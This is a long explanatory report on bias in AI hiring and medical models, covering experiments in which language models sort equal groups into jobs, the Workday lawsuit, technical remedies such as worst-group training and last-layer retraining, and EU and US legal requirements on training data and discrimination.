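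The researchers ran every applicant through every model to check whether some people were a poor fit for everything they applied to. Each person got at least one recommendation. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

In the two studies of shared software, the pymetrics models put Black applicants at a disadvantage in many jobs, whereas the language models slightly favoured Black candidates or treated them equally. Both findings can be true because the language models compared candidates with controlled qualifications, while the pymetrics models scored how real people played the games. Equal treatment of identical résumés therefore does not guarantee similar selection rates among actual applicants.

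### Stereotypes from early luck

A hiring system can also develop a bias from its own experience. In the hiring game with four invented peoples, Wu and colleagues found that language models sorted equally able groups into different jobs. The researchers adapted the game from a psychology experiment by Xuechunzi Bai and others.

The jobs belong to four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors, with ten vacancies in each. Suppose a player fills the first doctor-type job with a member of the Tufa, one of the invented peoples, and keeps hiring Tufas for such jobs until one fails. Each hire has a 90% chance of success, so the expected number of Tufas hired before the player tries another group is

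1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

out of ten, compared with 2.5 if the groups had equal shares. The player's record then contains many successful Tufa doctors and hardly any from the other groups. Like police who find crime only where they patrol, the player learns only about the people it hires.

This strategy also prevents models from detecting real differences between groups. In another version of the experiment, each group had a 90% success rate in its best class of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not improve their accuracy.

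More information about individuals reduced the sorting. In a version about resettling refugees, the researchers added each person's age and education, and the sorting index, which runs from 0 to 2, fell by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoos lowered it by 0.42. Making diversity part of the stated goal reduced sorting the most, bringing the index below the level of random hiring for almost every model except Gemini. The researchers caution that a diversity goal could reduce the number of successful hires if groups differ in something relevant, such as education.

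This kind of bias can develop in systems that store the results of earlier hires and use them to make later decisions, but not in a tool that scores each résumé separately and receives no information about what happened to the people it chose. Testing a system that uses past results with pairs of identical résumés before anyone uses it would not reveal the bias, because the bias would not have developed yet.

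### Lawsuits

Discrimination is easier to prove when someone has written it into the software than when a model has learned it. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused it of programming its system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A model that has learned to disfavour older people contains no such rule, and a rejected applicant who sees only their own result cannot tell whether the model rejects older people more often.

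*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the company that supplies such software can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the personnel-software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its screening tools had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software screens out applicants. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

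In June 2026, as Sunil reports, a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its software screened out applicants in violation of California law and the federal ban on discrimination against workers with disabilities. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

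## What reduces the gaps and the skew, and what the law requires

Developers can try to correct a model's errors by changing its data, its training or its output, and the people who use it can restrict and supervise it. Which remedy works depends on the cause of the errors, and several remedies require knowing which group each person belongs to.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to collect more examples of whatever is missing. This works for gaps the developer knows about, such as a make of scanner that produced few of the training images. It is slow when the cases are rare, and it doesn't help if the labels are wrong.

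Reweighting changes how much each existing example counts. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land but only 56 of waterbirds on land. To make all four combinations of bird and background count equally, a developer multiplies the loss on each photograph by

total photographs / (4 × photographs in its group).

The weight is 0.34 for a landbird on land and 21.4 for a waterbird on land, so the background no longer predicts the bird. Discarding photographs until each group has 56 gives the same balance but leaves only 224 of the 4,795. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites research in which both methods, carefully tuned, were competitive with more elaborate ones. But neither method adds information about waterbirds on land, because the training set still has only the same 56 photographs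 of them, which a large network can memorise.

Synthetic examples can add new combinations. A program can paste a waterbird onto a forest background, but the developer first has to know that the background is a problem. An image generator can produce whole new pictures, though it may draw a group badly if it was trained on few examples of that group. Training first on artificial chest X-rays, for example, narrowed the gap in under-diagnosis modestly at best.

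Adding people from a small group to a dataset may also matter less than many developers assume. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged the training data from seven datasets in controlled ways. In one experiment they removed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's examples, and in another they changed a growing share of that group's positive labels to negative, as a prejudiced assessor might.

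They left the test data undamaged, which makes a large difference. Suppose 100 women in a test set are suitable for a job, and biased assessors mark 40 of them as unsuitable. A model that has learned the assessors' bias rejects the same 40. It looks perfect when judged by the assessors' labels, because it finds all 60 women they marked as suitable, but it finds only 60 of the 100 who are suitable according to the true labels.

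The table gives the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases that the model found, in percentage points.

| Task and attribute | Undamaged data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | 80% of positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
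| Reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |

Removing most of a group hardly changed the gap, while wrong labels often widened it a great deal. In the reoffending data, however, the gap was only 15 points after every positive label in the group was changed, and the model found fewer positive cases in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues link such differences between datasets to how much the other features reveal about a person's group. When they removed the features most closely related to sex from the income data, wrong labels widened the gap less.

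The researchers removed people without changing the mix of labels among those who remained, so a rule learned from one group could still work for the other. Waterbirds, by contrast, has few examples of particular combinations of bird and background, which creates a misleading link between the two. The study is good evidence that a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how a model will treat it, but not that gaps in coverage are harmless. The test sets were also free only of the damage that the researchers had added, so they kept existing flaws such as the doubtful reoffending labels.

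### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of whichever group had the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss on training examples from group g. Suppose one group supplies 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the loss is simply the error rate.

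| | Errors in large group | Errors in small group | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.2% |

Ordinary training selects model 1 because it makes fewer errors overall, while worst-group training selects model 2 because its error rate on its worst group is 12%, compared with 40% for model 1. Worst-group training requires a group label for every training example, but not for new cases.

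Worst-group training can fail when a network is large enough to fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is little left to improve. When networks were trained to that point on the celebrity faces, worst-group training and ordinary training both got 41.1% of the worst group right. On the bird photographs, worst-group training still helped, raising the figure from 60.0% to 76.9%.

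Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early, before the networks could fit every training example. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks. The third task in this table is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions in its training data often contain words such as "never", so networks learn to treat those words as signs of contradiction.

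| Task | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average accuracy | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Stopping early is not enough by itself. Ordinary training stopped at a similar point got only 6.7% of the worst group of birds right.

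The method protects only the groups that developers define in advance. A model can do well for women and for Black people and still do badly for Black women. Defining finer groups leaves fewer examples in each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two possible labels make 80 combinations.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network uses the features that earlier layers extracted to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues studied whether a network that relies on the background has still learned to recognise the bird. They trained networks on versions of the bird photographs in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

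| Training photographs with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

All three networks could recognise the birds almost equally well without the background. The remedy is to keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the last one on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard tests. Even for large image networks, the retraining took minutes on one graphics processor.

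These bird networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned a good deal about birds. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy clue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. These networks usually learned the harder clue too, except when the easy clue was always right and the other was much harder, such as telling cars from trucks.

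Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. Retraining on features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. A balanced set can also become out of date if the examples within a rare group change between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining became much less accurate on coloured digits after such a change.

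### Learning what each class looks like

An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is for a given picture, so it can stop improving once the background gives the answer. A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like. For a picture x it picks the label y with the highest value of

p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(x | y) is how probable the picture is among those with that label and p(y) is how common the label is. Modelling the whole picture means modelling the bird as well as the background.

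*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, published in December 2025, does this for images with diffusion models. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it. The model then predicts that noise twice, once given the label "landbird" and once given the label "waterbird". The program repeats this with different noise and picks the label with the smaller average error.

The researchers trained every model from scratch and without group labels, so they could balance the data for last-layer retraining only by class, with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds regardless of background.

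| Test | Ordinary | Last layer, balanced by class | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, worst group | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Later satellite images, worst region | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier did best on all five, but its advantage on hair was tiny, and it still got nearly two-thirds of the satellite images from the worst region wrong. Accuracy on online comments like those in the training data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The method is also slow when there are many labels, because the model has to evaluate each one separately. The 79.4% on birds is not comparable with the 86.0% from worst-group training, because those networks had first learned from other pictures.

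### When nobody has recorded the groups

Balancing by class did not help with the bird photographs, because the classes were still linked to the backgrounds. It helped with hair colour because blond hair is rare in that collection.

Other methods guess which group each example belongs to. One trains a network, treats the examples it gets wrong as the rare group, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In the same comparison, this method scored 32.9% for the worst group of birds and 42.1% for the worst group on hair colour, which is worse than ordinary training. Such methods often score higher in other papers because, as Kirichenko and colleagues explain, developers usually choose the settings using validation data with many examples of the rare groups. They would not have such data if the groups were really unknown.

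Dehdashtian and colleagues note that image datasets seldom include people's own descriptions of their sex or race, so most such labels are annotators' guesses from appearance. Labels also cover only the groups somebody thought to record. For example, no developer would have balanced a set of skin cancer pictures for rulers before someone noticed that rulers appeared in them.

### Changing the output

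Some remedies change a model's answers without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues did this by applying constraints to whole batches of cooking pictures. A simpler method is to use a separate threshold for each group.

Suppose a hospital flags patients whom a model scores at 50% or more, but the model misses more disease in group B. If the model underestimates risk in group B, so that a score of 30% means a 50% chance of disease, lowering that group's threshold to 30% corrects the mistake without reducing accuracy. If the scores are right, lowering the threshold adds errors. Among 100 people in group B with scores between 30% and 50%, averaging 40%, flagging everyone finds 40 more ill people but creates 60 false alarms, a net increase of 20 errors. That may be worthwhile if a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary second test, but the same reasoning would justify flagging people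 in group A with those scores.

Separate thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's group when it makes the decision. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer may still replace the test or change what it measures.

Prompting is easier, because an employer can add an instruction without access to the model's parameters. In the hiring game with invented peoples, a stated diversity goal usually reduced sorting to below the level random hiring would produce. To get below that level, a model has to take group membership into account, and doing this with real applicants could be illegal discrimination. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that members of majority groups don't have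 to meet a higher standard of proof in such cases. Telling a model to ignore ethnicity avoids that legal problem, but the languages and clubs on a résumé can still affect the model's scores.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system would make fewer mistakes if it could detect cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person. Developers usually give each input an uncertainty score and set a limit above which the system does not answer. One way to get the score is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the aim with a model trained on part of a wave. Outside that part, its predictions are wrong, but its uncertainty score also rises, which warns the user.

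The warning is not reliable. In another of his examples, a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothes. Some of the clothes got low uncertainty scores and some of the digits got high ones, so no cutoff could separate the two perfectly.

The detector has the same problem as the model, because it also learns what a familiar input looks like from a finite dataset. If it uses the network's internal numbers, it can miss any difference that those numbers leave out. For example, if a bird classifier mostly registers the background, its detector could treat a photo of a deer in a forest as familiar. Developers also need some unfamiliar inputs to choose and test the limit, and those are another finite sample. A limit that flags pictures of clothes among digits may miss letters, which look much more like digits.

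Declining to answer can also be unfair. Suppose a model was trained on fewer examples from group B, so its predictions for that group are less certain, and it declines 5% of cases in group A and 30% in group B. The answers it gives may be equally accurate for both groups, but people in group B have to wait for a human decision six times as often.

When a model relies on a shortcut, the opposite can happen, because it assigns high confidence to its mistakes. In this example, the model declines the cases where its confidence is lowest.

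| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors if it answers everything | 50 (5%) | 40 (40%) |
| Cases declined | 100, including 40 errors | 10, including 2 errors |
| Errors among the rest | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 38 of 90 (42%) |

The overall error rate falls from 8.2% to 4.8%, while the small group's rate rises slightly. To notice either problem, a developer has to count refusals and remaining errors separately for each group, which again requires group labels.

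### Restricting and supervising use

An operator can also keep a system away from cases it handles badly, as Waymo did by restricting its cars where flooding was likely. A hospital could use a model only for adults and only with the makes of scanner in the model's training data. This works only if people can tell in advance which cases are outside the limits.

Human review can catch errors, but it doesn't always. Doctors did little to correct the biased risk scores used to allocate extra care, and a remote worker gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's own judgements moved towards a biased program's answers. Reviewers are more useful when they have information that the model lacked and enough time to consider it.

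Monitoring after release can reveal failures that no test set contained. It has to be done at each site, because corrections that made models fair at one hospital often failed at others. It is also slow for small groups. By the rule of three, a hospital that sees 20 patients a month from one group would need 15 months without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In hiring, monitoring cannot catch some errors, because employers do not find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

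### What Article 10 requires

Most duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 covers the data that providers, the companies that develop these systems, use to train, validate and test them. The July 2026 version, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", given the system's intended purpose.

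The law also requires providers to state what they assume the data measure, a rule that would have covered the use of medical costs as a stand-in for illness. They must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as in predictive policing. The data must also reflect the places and conditions in which people will use the system. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, applies the quality standard to labels as well. This matters because wrong labels did far more damage than people missing from the data in most of Ceccon and colleagues' tests.

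None of this applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay gives European standards bodies time to finish technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that regulators will presume that a provider who follows the published standards complies with the matching duties. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists a draft meant to define ways to measure representativeness and completeness. This will be hard, and in the presentation *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport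 (2025), who heads the working group, was still asking for help with measures of bias.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on a list of questions for checking whether a hiring system meets the Act's requirements. A company that builds such a system on someone else's language model is responsible for compliance, but the model's maker has much of the technical information. The company can test the system's decisions but may be unable to check what text the model learned from.

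### Whether data can be "complete"

If "complete" meant containing every situation a system will meet, no provider could comply. The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be representative, complete and free of errors, without qualification. Lawmakers then weakened the wording, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes "sufficiently representative" as an attempt by the European Parliament to narrow the obligation.

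Under the final text, completeness depends on the system's intended purpose. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. A provider can therefore make the duty easier to meet by narrowing the intended use. A chest X-ray model for adults at hospitals with two named makes of scanner needs far fewer kinds of example than one for all patients on any scanner. Even so, some of its patients will have rare combinations of diseases, and new diseases will appear after data collection ends.

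The Act seems to allow for this. It requires providers to identify gaps that prevent compliance, which implies that other gaps are acceptable. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on the use of social-media data in AI research, similarly interprets the standard as applying to the statistical properties of a dataset as a whole. On this interpretation, a provider may give up some data quality to protect privacy if it documents the choice and tests the consequences.

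So a provider can meet the duty if "complete" means that it has looked for gaps, filled those it reasonably could and explained why the rest are tolerable. The Good-Turing estimate could help, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a kind of situation and what probability of meeting a kind missing from the data is acceptable. Article 10 doesn't settle either question, so the standards or the courts will have to.

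### Using sensitive data to find bias

To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs to know people's ethnicity. European privacy law places special restrictions on using data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act widened the Act's exception to these restrictions and moved it to a new Article 4a.

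According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* page, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital could therefore use its own patients' sensitive data to check a model for bias under the same conditions. The article does not require this wider group to look for bias.

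The strict wording follows advice from the EU's data-protection bodies. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they recommended that companies use such data only where strictly necessary. Davenport said his group was not writing a standard for the exception partly because "strictly necessary" is hard to define. The duty to delete the data could also cause trouble, because a bias can return when a developer retrains the model or a hospital buys a new scanner, and the company might then have to collect the data again.

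Access to the data does not guarantee that bias will be corrected. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* makes this point about the earlier version of the rule, and the tests of worst-group training support it. In those tests, knowing the groups allowed large improvements, but the worst group still did worse than average.

### The law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 10. Its discrimination laws apply to AI as they do to any other selection method, and they mostly concern the decision, not the data behind it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer may not treat applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also may not use a neutral test that disproportionately screens out one of these groups, unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. This second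 rule, known as disparate impact, suits biases that a model has learned, because applicants don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority, but the order did not stop private lawsuits such as the one against Workday.

Some states have gone further. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that placed duties on developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is narrower, concentrates on the outcomes of automated decisions, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

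It is unclear how soon Colorado will enforce the law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law. The state attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to prepare. Learned biases are seldom intentional, so many would escape early enforcement if the state kept the promise.

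An Illinois law on AI in employment has applied since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected attributes. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's privacy law, which covers only certain businesses, so many automated systems may fall outside them, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.
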